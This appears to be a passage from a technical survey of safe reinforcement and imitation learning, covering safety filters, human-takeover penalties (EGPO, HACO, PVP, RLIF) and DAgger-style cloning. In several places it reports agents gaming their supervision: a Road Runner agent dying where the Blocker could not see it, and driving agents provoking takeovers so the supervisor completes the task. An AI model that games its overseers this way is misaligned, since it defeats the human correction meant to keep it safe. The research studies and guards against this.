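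At each update, the algorithm then searches for the policy change that most improves the predicted reward while staying close to the old policy and meeting the constraint. This is constrained policy optimization, which did badly on the crossing task without a filter. If approximation errors leave no change that meets the constraint, the algorithm makes one that lowers the imaginary cost. It prioritizes safety early in training and reward later. In principle, no amount of task reward can make up for an unsafe proposal under this method, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a correction penalty.

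The developers also prove that a policy with no imaginary cost behaves identically with and without the filter, because removing a filter that never changes an action has no effect. The same argument applies to a policy whose corrections are all 0, so it is no reason to prefer imaginary costs to correction sizes. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment and an exact simulator, and it requires every trajectory to be free of imaginary cost, while the algorithm controls only an expected value.

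### Results with the filter on and off

The experiments used TRPO as the underlying algorithm on nine tasks in which a robot travels to a goal. Most tasks used a simple point-shaped robot with one, four or eight hazards or pillars. The others had one hazard and a swimming, four-legged or two-legged robot. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can cross with a penalty, while pillars are solid.

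In the last round of training, with the filter on, S-3PO had a cost of 0 on seven tasks and 0.0001 on the swimmer. On the two-legged walker, its cost was 0.27, slightly more than TRPO had without a filter (0.24). One likely reason is that the filter's guarantee assumes the robot can produce any required acceleration, which a walking robot can't. Over the whole of training, the claim of zero violations also fails on two other tasks, though the average cost per step was only 0.0002.

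The developers then tested the policies without the filter. The Lagrangian agents never had one. Costs in the table are totals per episode, averaged over two runs.

| Task | Cost, Lagrangian | Cost, filter alone | Cost, S-3PO | Return, filter alone | Return, S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| 4 hazards | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| 8 hazards | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2.59 | 2.42 |
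| 1 pillar | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 | 2.56 |
| 4 pillars | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 2.57 | 2.25 |
| 8 pillars | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| Swimmer | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 2.58 | 2.60 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0 | 2.65 | 2.20 |
| Two-legged robot | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 2.64 | 2.61 |

On six tasks, S-3PO's policies had a lower cost than those trained with the filter alone, but on eight they had a lower return. The largest reduction in cost was on a task with eight pillars, where the return was 22% lower. The filter also intervened much less often under S-3PO. With the point-shaped robot, it intervened on 0.6% to 3.4% of training steps, compared with 18% to 35% when used alone. With the two-legged robot, S-3PO had little effect on the cost or the number of interventions.

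Removing the filter did far less damage here than to the drones trained with small correction penalties. Even the policies trained with the filter alone kept almost their full return. A robot can drive across a hazard and continue to the goal, whereas a drone that loses its filter may fall.

The Lagrangian results are a weak test of adjustable weights. The developers set the cost limit to 0, and since the cost can't be negative, the weight could only rise. It also rose slowly, because with a step size of 0.005 and a cost of 0.5, the ordinary update adds 0.0025 each time, or 0.5 over 200 rounds of training. Unless the weight started high, the agents trained under a very small penalty, which would explain why they were often little safer than agents with no constraint.

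None of the S-3PO experiments trained an agent on a reward penalty for corrections. The comparison with a correction-size cost changed only what the constraint measured, so it doesn't test whether training with a constraint works better than training with a penalty. Two runs per method are also too few to show how reliably S-3PO produces a policy that is safe without its filter.

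## Human takeovers used as demonstrations and as penalties

When a human supervisor takes over from a learning agent, the timing indicates that the agent was going wrong, and the supervisor's actions show what to do instead. A designer can turn the timing into an intervention penalty and the actions into demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used both in 2018, and later researchers tested agents that learn mainly from one or the other.

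In two driving studies, agents trained without a penalty for human takeovers failed completely because they learned to cause takeovers. On simulated robots, penalizing takeovers worked better than copying the supervisor's actions when the supervisor acted badly but judged well when to step in.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

The penalty that Chen and Liu tried in the obstacle crossing came from an experiment with video games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play three Atari games at reduced speed. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty instead of the game's reward. The agent did not train on the safe action as a demonstration.

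A person cannot watch an agent for tens of millions of frames, so after about 4.5 hours the researchers replaced the person with the Blocker, a neural network they had trained to predict which actions the person would block. They set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some safe actions. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

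Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. The supervisor could prevent each one at the last moment without being good at the game.

The method prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents with no supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the method lowered the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

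An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had eventually let the death rate rise almost to that of an unsupervised agent. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked different from the rest of the game. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. An intervention penalty can't discourage a mistake that the supervisor doesn't recognize, and in this game the agent could earn more reward by making such mistakes.

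Saunders and colleagues also tested the penalty without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the highest return the agent could earn. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped, and the agents learned the games more slowly than those with a Blocker.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned from the penalties. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. It attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode while it was still learning, 0.003 when the researchers stopped its learning, and none when they also made it always choose its most likely action. The algorithm was A3C, an on-policy relative of A2C, which discards its records after each update. Once the agent stops making a mistake, its new data contains no penalties for it, and other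 updates can undo what it learned. A larger penalty wouldn't solve this, because the agent has to make the mistake again to receive it.

Successful penalties also make it harder to train a Blocker. In Pong the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 showed one, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In Space Invaders, an agent penalized for shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the others. The researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for 70 hours to see enough examples, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

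### A limit on takeovers

In three later studies, researchers trained agents to drive in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads, traffic and obstacles. The agents controlled steering, acceleration and braking, and the researchers tested them alone on roads they had not trained on.

The first paper, *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), used a trained policy as the supervisor in its main tests. This expert, which had an 86% success rate, took over when the agent chose an action that the expert would have been very unlikely to choose itself. The method, EGPO, maximises task reward while limiting how many steps the expert controls, much like the cost limits in the previous section. The limit is 20 steps per episode, although episodes can last 1,500 steps. A PID controller adjusts the weight of the penalty for expert control.

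EGPO builds on SAC and stores the expert's actions as experience. It also trains the critic with a ranking term from conservative Q-learning. On takeover steps, this term lowers the value of the policy's own actions and raises the value of the expert's. In the running example, it lowers the value of the proposed 3 and raises the value of the safe 1, so the critic's estimate increases as the action moves from 3 towards 1. Unlike a copying loss, the ranking term affects the policy only through the critic.

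After about 200,000 steps, the agents reached their destinations in 85% of test episodes, almost as often as the expert, and had 0.56 collisions per episode compared with the expert's 1.26. Agents trained by behaviour cloning on 250,000 steps of expert driving had a success rate of 57%. They had fewer collisions (0.13 per episode) but drove at an average of 15 km/h instead of 28.

Removing the limit on takeovers reduced the success rate to zero. The agent earned task reward while the expert drove, so it learned to head for the edge of the road, where the expert would take over and complete the route. When tested alone, it drove off the road. Removing the ranking term lowered the success rate only from 85% to 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs. The agent still had the expert's actions as stored experience, so this result doesn't show that demonstrations were unimportant.

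The takeover rule made a larger difference than the ranking term. When the expert took over based on distance from other vehicles and the road edge, success fell to 57%.

The researchers also tried EGPO once with a human supervisor on a single road layout. The agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, with about 6 collisions during training. SAC with an adjustable violation penalty needed 185,000 steps for a similar result and had about 450 collisions.

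### Driving without a task reward

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, replaced the expert policy with a person at a steering wheel and removed the task reward. Their method, HACO, trains the policy to maximise

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + entropy − *K*(*s*, *a*)

The entropy term is SAC's bonus for varied actions. *Q* learns the person's preferences from the ranking term, and ordinary critic updates with a reward of zero carry those values back to earlier states. *K* is a second critic that predicts future takeover penalties.

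The penalty applies only to the first step of a takeover and depends on the angle between the agent's action and the person's:

penalty = 1 − cosine of the angle

Suppose the agent drives straight ahead at full acceleration. If the person brakes, the two actions point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If the person only steers, the angle between the two actions is 90 degrees and the penalty is 1. If the person accelerates gently, the penalty is 0, because the formula ignores how strong an action is. The agent can avoid the penalty while accelerating far too hard, although it can still learn to slow down from the ranking term.

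Training took 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person was in control for 8,316 of those steps. There were about 30 safety violations during training, and the agents succeeded in 83% of test episodes. SAC with a violation penalty had a similar success rate (82%), but it needed a million steps and committed about 2,770 violations.

Without the takeover penalty, the success rate was again zero because the agent drove straight for the road's edge, even though there was no task reward to gain. Li and colleagues explain that the critic was estimating the value of the person and the agent driving together, so it could still assign a high value to a situation in which the person would take over.

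A constant penalty of 1 for each takeover also gave a success rate of zero, and the agent never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers. By the time a person reacts, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a constant penalty then punishes the correction. The angle-based penalty is close to zero if the agent is already doing what the person would do. But that also makes it smaller than the constant penalty in such cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's form from that of its size. The comparison was also based on a single run.

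### Labelling values instead of rewards

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a study that first appeared in 2023, used neither a task reward nor a separate takeover penalty. Their method, PVP, gives the critic fixed targets on takeover steps, +1 for the person's action *h* and −1 for the agent's rejected action *a*:

*L* = (*Q*(*s*, *h*) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, *a*) + 1)²

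As in HACO, critic updates with no reward then spread these values to other states. The main tests used TD3.

Using the same +1 and −1 as rewards doesn't work. The environment executed only the person's action, so the state that would have followed the agent's action is unknown, and the critic can't compute a target for that action. This leaves a reward of +1 on every takeover step and no −1. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always be in control.

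Value labels avoid this, at least in part, because TD3 computes each target from the value of the action the policy would take next. If the policy would still choose a rejected action in the next state, that action's value is −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the step before is −0.99, and for the step before that about −0.98. Actions that lead to a takeover therefore get low values too. This can't be the full explanation, since HACO's critic also lowers the value of rejected actions, and HACO still needed a penalty.

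HACO's ranking term keeps pushing the two values apart however large the gap already is, whereas PVP's labels give them fixed targets of +1 and −1. When the researchers replaced the labels with the ranking term in CARLA, another driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73% to 27%.

PVP also draws half of every training batch from takeover steps. A person may spend only a few steps per episode showing the agent how to pull away from a standstill. Without the fixed share, the agent may rarely train on those steps, because thousands of ordinary records outnumber them. It then forgets how to start, much as the Pong agent forgot its penalties. The success rate in CARLA fell to 33% without this balancing.

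With a person using a keyboard, PVP reached a success rate of 86% in MetaDrive after 40,000 steps, of which the person controlled 14,600. There were about 77 collisions during training. The researchers also ran HACO in this set-up and measured a success rate of 14%, compared with the 83% that Li and colleagues had reported. The two studies used different control devices, and probably different people. A gap this large is a reason not to rank these methods by a single study.

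| Change to the method | Test success before | Test success after |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO without the limit on takeovers | 85% | 0% |
| EGPO without the ranking term | 85% | 80% |
| EGPO without the task reward | 85% | 79% |
| HACO without the takeover penalty | 83% | 0% |
| HACO with a constant takeover penalty | 83% | 0% |
| PVP without spreading values to other states | 86% | 22% |
| PVP with the task reward added | 86% | 76% |

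The EGPO figures are averages of five runs, but the changed versions of HACO and PVP appear to have been run only once each. No test removed the person's actions from the training data entirely, and none removed only PVP's −1 labels. The table therefore shows that two of the methods needed a takeover penalty, but not that a penalty alone would have been enough.

Methods that only copy the person's actions can't learn to cause takeovers, because a copying loss doesn't account for what happens later. But they often failed in tests by Li and colleagues. HG-DAgger, which trains with a copying loss on takeover actions, succeeded in only 4% of test episodes, and a version that gives takeover steps more weight succeeded in 64%. Both had first trained on 30,000 steps of human driving.

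### Learning only from the fact of a takeover

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes furthest in treating takeovers as penalties. The reward is −1 on the step just before a takeover and 0 on every other step, with no task reward, copying loss or ranking term. The supervisor's actions are stored as training experience, and the agent can learn that they were poor. It learns with an off-policy algorithm based on SAC.

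Luo and colleagues argue that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. With a copying loss, the car would learn to brake hard in that situation, when it should have avoided the situation altogether. Suppose following too closely leads to a takeover penalty of −1 three steps later, and the discount factor is 0.9. Following too closely is then worth −0.9³, or about −0.73, while keeping a safe distance is worth 0. The critic can learn to rate the safe distance higher even if nobody has demonstrated it during a takeover.

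The researchers compared RLIF with DAgger, an imitation method that copies an expert's actions in states the agent visits, and with HG-DAgger. The tasks were to turn a pen in a simulated robot hand and to make two simulated robots, a walker and a hopper, move forward. The supervising experts were trained policies of different quality. An expert level of 40% means the expert earned 40% of a reference score, which is set at 100.

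In the main version of RLIF, whether the expert took over depended on a separate reference critic. If the critic scored the expert's action above the agent's by more than a set margin, the expert took over with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise with a probability of about 5%. This setup represents a person who can recognize bad driving without being a good driver. In HG-DAgger, the expert took over either at random or when its action differed enough from the agent's.

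| Task and expert level | RLIF, takeovers by value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, takeovers by difference | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
| Pen, 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 29 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker, 70% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
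| Hopper, 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 | 43 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

The expert's quality limited how well an agent could perform by copying. On the walker task with random takeovers, HG-DAgger, which copies the expert, scored 113, 70 and 20 with experts at the 110%, 70% and 20% levels. RLIF with value-based takeovers scored at least 100 with all three. RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger was largest when the expert was poor, and small or absent when the expert was excellent.

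However, RLIF differed from HG-DAgger in both its training objective and the timing of its takeovers, which was set using the reference critic. Random takeovers allow a closer comparison. With the 20% expert on the walker, they reduced RLIF's score from 103 to 19, about the same as HG-DAgger's, so the whole advantage in that case came from the timing. On the hopper, RLIF did much better than copying even with random takeovers, which is harder to explain because random penalties contain no information about the agent's actions. The small set of stored data that RLIF started with may have helped.

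Luo and colleagues also derive limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the policy behind the reference critic 95, and the expert 60. Ignoring an error term that is the same for both methods, DAgger can fall short by at most 40, the gap between the expert and the best policy. RLIF can fall short by at most 5, because its limit is the smaller of the expert's gap and the reference policy's gap. The researchers conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions. But the result shows only that RLIF has the better guarantee, since a method can do much better than its guarantee.

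### What a takeover penalty assumes about the supervisor

A penalty can work better than copying only if takeovers happen more often after bad actions than after good ones. When Luo and colleagues made the reference critic less accurate, the trained policies got worse. The timing of takeovers may also explain a result that seems to conflict with theirs. When Peng, Li and colleagues replaced their expert with policies that had success rates of 60% and 30%, the agents earned lower returns and had more collisions during training. In their method, EGPO, the same policy decides when to take over and what to do afterwards, so a weaker expert made both worse. In Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, an accurate critic still decided when the poor experts took over.

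The supervisor also has to take over when the agent makes no progress. Under RLIF's reward, the best possible return is 0, and any policy that never causes a takeover gets it. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent collisions, a car that stays parked gets the best return. The HACO agent trained with a constant penalty did end up parked, although late takeovers may have been the reason. A copying loss would push a parked agent towards driving if the supervisor had at some point shown it how to pull away.

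Reaction delay is harder to avoid. If the agent acts ten times per second and a person needs half a second to react, the takeover comes five steps after the mistake. A penalty on the last step before the takeover may then punish a harmless action, and the critic needs many takeovers to learn which earlier action was the mistake. *Res-HIL* addresses this by spreading the penalty over several steps.

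The agent seems to learn more from frequent, short takeovers than from rare, long ones. When the person supervising HACO took over less often and stayed in control for longer, test success fell from 83% to 40%, though this was also a single run. HACO penalizes only the first step of a takeover, so fewer, longer takeovers supply fewer penalties for the same amount of demonstration.

The supervisor's style can also affect the result. Supervisors usually slow the car down to rescue it, and Li and colleagues found that the agents they trained drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions. Peng, Mo and colleagues found that an agent whose actions varied randomly was tiring to supervise because the car swerved without warning. PVP's success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 20% with such an agent.

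They also derive a limit on how often undesirable actions will occur during training. Let κ be the chance, at each step, that the agent does something undesirable and the person lets it pass. Let ε be the chance that the person's own action is undesirable, and ψ the share of steps on which the person is in control. The expected discounted number of undesirable actions is at most

(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

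If γ is 0.99, κ is 0.001, ε is 0.01 and ψ is 0.4, the limit is 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. If the agent improves until the person controls only 5% of steps, the limit falls to 0.15, and most of that comes from mistakes the person fails to notice. Clumsy corrections therefore matter mainly early in training, but inattention matters throughout.

### Takeovers on real robots

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with seven joints, supervised by a person with a 3D mouse. In one task, the robot had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using only camera images. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets and pauses. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds. A task reward for unfolding cloth would be hard to write, but a person can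 easily see when the robot is going wrong.

HIL-SERL, a later system for real robots, uses takeovers mainly as demonstrations. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), which builds on this line of work, HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections in two memories, one for demonstrations and one for the agent's ordinary experience. Chen and Liu and PVP's developers also kept corrections in a separate memory, so three groups have dealt with the rarity of corrections in much the same way.

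In all of these systems a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the right action. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learning agent, which also decides when to hand back control. A person remains ready to take over if this agent fails. The Blocker in the Atari experiments had a similar role, but it learned from a fixed set of human decisions, while the new intervention agent keeps learning alongside the robot's policy. This could help it recognize mistakes that were absent from its early data, such as the Road Runner agent's route along the top of the screen. But the same action may then cause a takeover in one week of training and not in the next, so a penalty based on those takeovers would keep changing while the critic was learning to predict it.

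## Copying a safe controller without a task reward

In most of the experiments so far, demonstrations supplemented a reward. Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations alone, so it needs no reward function, and the agent never has to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. But the agent learns only about states the demonstrator visited, and a small mistake can take it outside them. Researchers have responded by collecting different demonstrations, adding a safety term to the copying loss, or using demonstrations to work out a reward or a constraint.

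### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a cloned policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in states the demonstrator visited. After its first mistake it is in an unfamiliar state, and in the worst case it goes wrong on every later step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal argument. In a task of *T* steps, the first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and the agent then loses the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. The expected loss is the sum of these products:

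Σ ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1) (*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

With an ε of 0.001, the agent loses an average of 4.9 steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. If the agent lost only one step per mistake, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version. Let *J* be a policy's expected total cost, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average error rate over the demonstrator's states. Then

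*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

This limit is about twice the sum above because the mistakes may all come early. For example, a policy could err with probability 0.1 on the first of 100 steps and never on later ones, which still gives an average rate of 0.001. It would lose all 100 steps a tenth of the time, or 10 steps on average, which equals *T*²ε.

### What DAgger changes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, which Luo and colleagues later compared with RLIF. The procedure is:

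1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy to copy it.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, so that a bad policy doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never visit.

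The new limit is

*J*(copy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policy visits, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. In the proof, the expert starts in control of the whole task, and the learned policy takes over one step at a time. Each handover adds at most *u* times the chance of a mistake at that step, and there are *T* handovers. If *u* is 3 and ε is 0.001, the limit is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200, so it grows in proportion to the length of the task.

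The guarantee for DAgger requires an expert who can label new states and a learner that can represent a policy that copies the expert well in all of them. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT* and a strongly convex training loss, which a neural network's loss generally isn't as a function of its parameters. The most important condition for safety is that *u* is small. A driver who drifts slightly can steer back, but if one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, *u* is as large as the number of remaining steps and the limit can again grow with *T*². The learner can also crash while driving to collect data.

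Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and the policy learned from about 1,000 examples per lap. With plain cloning, more laps of data did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Cloned policies therefore had no examples of being right up against an obstacle, and they often got stuck there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labelled those positions and later policies learned to get free.

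### When cloning does better, and when it does worse

The quadratic growth is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the growth can be linear in the length of the task if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and one policy serves for every step. The training loss must also be the logarithmic loss, which is the negative log of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. The analysis covers whole episodes instead of single steps. If enough demonstrations reduce the chance of any departure from the expert during an episode to 10%, the agent loses at most 10 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and 20 in a task of 200.

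They also proved that asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, can't improve on this in general without further assumptions. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with task length after they adjusted for the larger total reward of longer tasks. They still expect interactive methods to have practical benefits that the theory doesn't cover.

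Copying can be even harder when actions are continuous, such as steering and thrust, because the copy is then almost never exact. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple, smooth policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in some stable systems. For example, an error of 1 centimetre that grows by 10% per step exceeds a metre after 49 steps. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from fixed demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

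### Missing recoveries and errors at the limit

A careful demonstrator makes the problem of unfamiliar states worse, because a driver who stays away from the edge of the road gives few examples of getting back from it. *SAFE-GIL* (2024) addresses this by disturbing the expert's actions during data collection to push the system towards failure. The disturbances simulate errors that the learner will make later, and the expert's responses show how to recover from them. A later version, described in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025), improved both safety and task performance in tests that included simulated four-legged robots and a real Crazyflie drone. The expert has to be able to cope with the disturbances, or collecting the data will cause accidents.

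The copying loss also penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they make the action unsafe. Suppose every action up to 1 is safe and the demonstrator chooses exactly 1. A policy whose outputs vary evenly around 1 with a typical error of 0.01 has a squared loss of only 0.0001, but half its actions are unsafe. If the demonstrator had chosen 0, an error of 0.5 in either direction would have been safe.

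Experts that race cars often drive near the limit. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports that small departures from the expert could send a simulated car off the track, such as in a tight, fast turn. Plain cloning consistently kept the car on the track only after many passes through the data had made the copy extremely precise. Adding a safety penalty with a weight of 10 to the copying loss gave a higher return with less training.

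### Separate steps for copying and safety

That approach adds two losses together, so the designer again has to choose a weight. A later study from the same research group, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026), alternates between the two goals instead. Each round starts with an ordinary copying step, followed by a block of safety steps that each pull the policy's outputs towards their projections onto the safe set. The safety steps use the same squared distance as the loss that Markgraf and colleagues added to reinforcement learning, but without a critic or a reward. After training, the policy runs without a filter.

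The running example shows what is wrong with adding the losses. Suppose the demonstrated action is 3, which is unsafe, and the limit is 1. For outputs above 1, the combined loss is

½(*a* − 3)² + ½λ(*a* − 1)²

and its lowest point is at *a* = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ). This is 2 for a weight λ of 1, 1.2 for a weight of 9 and 1.02 for a weight of 99. No finite weight brings the output down to 1, because the safety term has no slope at the limit while the copying term still pulls upwards. A large weight also requires smaller training steps. In this example the step size has to be below 2/(1 + λ), or 0.02 for a weight of 99, and that slows down the copying too.

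Suppose each copying step moves the output a tenth of the way to 3, and each safety step halves its distance above 1. With one safety step per round, the output settles at about 1.18. If the copying step stays the same size, three safety steps bring this to about 1.03 and seven to about 1.002. Cao and Borrelli increase the number of safety steps with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which in theory is enough to reduce the excess to zero.

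They analysed two versions. One calculates the projected actions once per block and keeps them as fixed targets. This version can get stuck, because a network fitting thousands of states may be unable to match every target exactly. The other recalculates the projections before every safety step, so the network only has to move each output into the safe set rather than to a particular point in it. Cloning an expert whose actions a filter has already corrected has the same weakness as fixed targets, since any remaining error can fall on the unsafe side.

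The guarantee for recalculated targets holds only if each safety step moves the outputs mostly in the intended direction. It covers only the states in the training data, so a policy can meet all the guarantee's conditions and still be unsafe in a state the data doesn't contain.

### A control problem with a known solution

The first test was to plan 20 accelerations for an object moving along a line. The best position was close to the edge of the allowed range, and the best plan that ignored the limits was unsafe in about 70% of the training states. Because the problem is simple, Cao and Borrelli could calculate the best safe plan and measure how far each learned plan was from it. The learner never received that plan. The training steps that improved its performance followed the slope of a known cost, which is equivalent to copying the best plan that ignored the limits.

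| Method | Training steps | Distance from best safe plan | Episodes outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 12,000 | 4.24 | 58% |
| Combined loss, weight 10 | 4,000 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Combined loss, weight 100 | 4,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Combined loss, weight 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Alternating, fewest safety steps | 1,200 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Alternating, most safety steps | 3,800 | 0.14 | 0% |

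The combined loss with a weight of 100 came closest to the best plan but went outside the limits in a tenth of episodes. Alternating was safe with less training and needed little tuning. These results are averages of three runs.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the task so that only 1.5% of states needed a correction. The network uses the same parameters in every state, so more than 93% of the change from the safety steps occurred in states that needed no correction, and adding more safety steps no longer brought the policy closer to the best one.

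### Racing without a filter

The second test was a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The expert, a model predictive controller, was fast but broke the limits in 31 of 120 test episodes. The policies collected data with DAgger, gradually taking over control from the expert. The safety filter compared 57 actions around each proposed action and picked the closest one from which the car could still brake and return to the centre of the track.

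Cao and Borrelli tested every policy without the filter, from 120 starting conditions per training run. Each episode lasted up to 80 seconds or 12 laps and counted as unsafe if it had even one violation. For methods with a fixed safety weight, the table gives results for a weight of 10. Each method had three or six runs.

| Method | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
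| Expert with filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Copying the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Copying the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Combined loss | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Combined loss, as many safety updates as alternating | 5.7% | 5.192 |
| Combined loss, self-adjusting weight | 12.8% to 15.6% | 5.178 to 5.201 |
| Alternating, one safety step | 11.7% | 5.142 |
| Alternating, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Alternating, recalculated targets | 1.0% | 5.139 |

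Copying the filtered expert more than halved the violations, but the copy still had far more than the filtered expert itself, so safe demonstrations don't guarantee a safe copy. The best version of the alternating method had 7 violations in 720 episodes and kept the lap time of plain copying. Four of its six runs had none. The combined loss with the same number of safety updates resulted in 41 violations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0087 in a test comparing whole runs).

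The results also depended on the safety weight, which in the alternating method scales the size of the safety steps.

| Safety weight | Violations, combined loss | Violations, alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 20.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 18.9% | 1.7% |

The combined loss has the same tuning problem as a reward penalty. Its best weight was 0.1, and at 10 it was slower and less safe than copying with no safety term. Cao and Borrelli say the weight in their method only has to be large enough. The results at 10 and 100 fit this claim, but at 1 the method was no safer than plain copying, so a designer still has to find a large enough weight. The comparison at equal weights is imperfect because the two methods used different optimization algorithms for the safety term.

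The racing task did not meet the conditions of the theory. The filter changed only 6% to 7.5% of the actions in the safety blocks, and most of the resulting change again occurred in states that needed no correction. To find out why the method worked anyway, Cao and Borrelli trained new policies by plain copying on the final data from earlier runs. The new policies broke the limits in 3.6% of episodes when the data came from a run of the alternating method, compared with 30.6% when it came from a plain copying run. The safety steps had apparently helped mainly by changing which states the car visited while the expert was labelling them. They did not repeat this test with data from the combined loss, so they can't say whether worse data explains its poor results.

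### A fast expert and a careful one

Two further methods bring the task reward back and use demonstrations to supply information about safety. Kwon, Lee and colleagues, in *Safe CoR* (2024), used two sets of demonstrations, one from an expert trained mainly for reward and one from an expert trained mainly for safety. They score each state by how close it is to the first set compared with the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the root-mean-square distances to the two sets, one version of the score, with its sensitivity setting at 1, is

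CoR = [1/(1 + Δ₁)] / [1/(1 + Δ₁) + 1/(1 + Δ₂)]

If a state is at a distance of 1 from the fast expert's states and 3 from the careful expert's, its score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. If the distances are swapped, its score is about 0.33.

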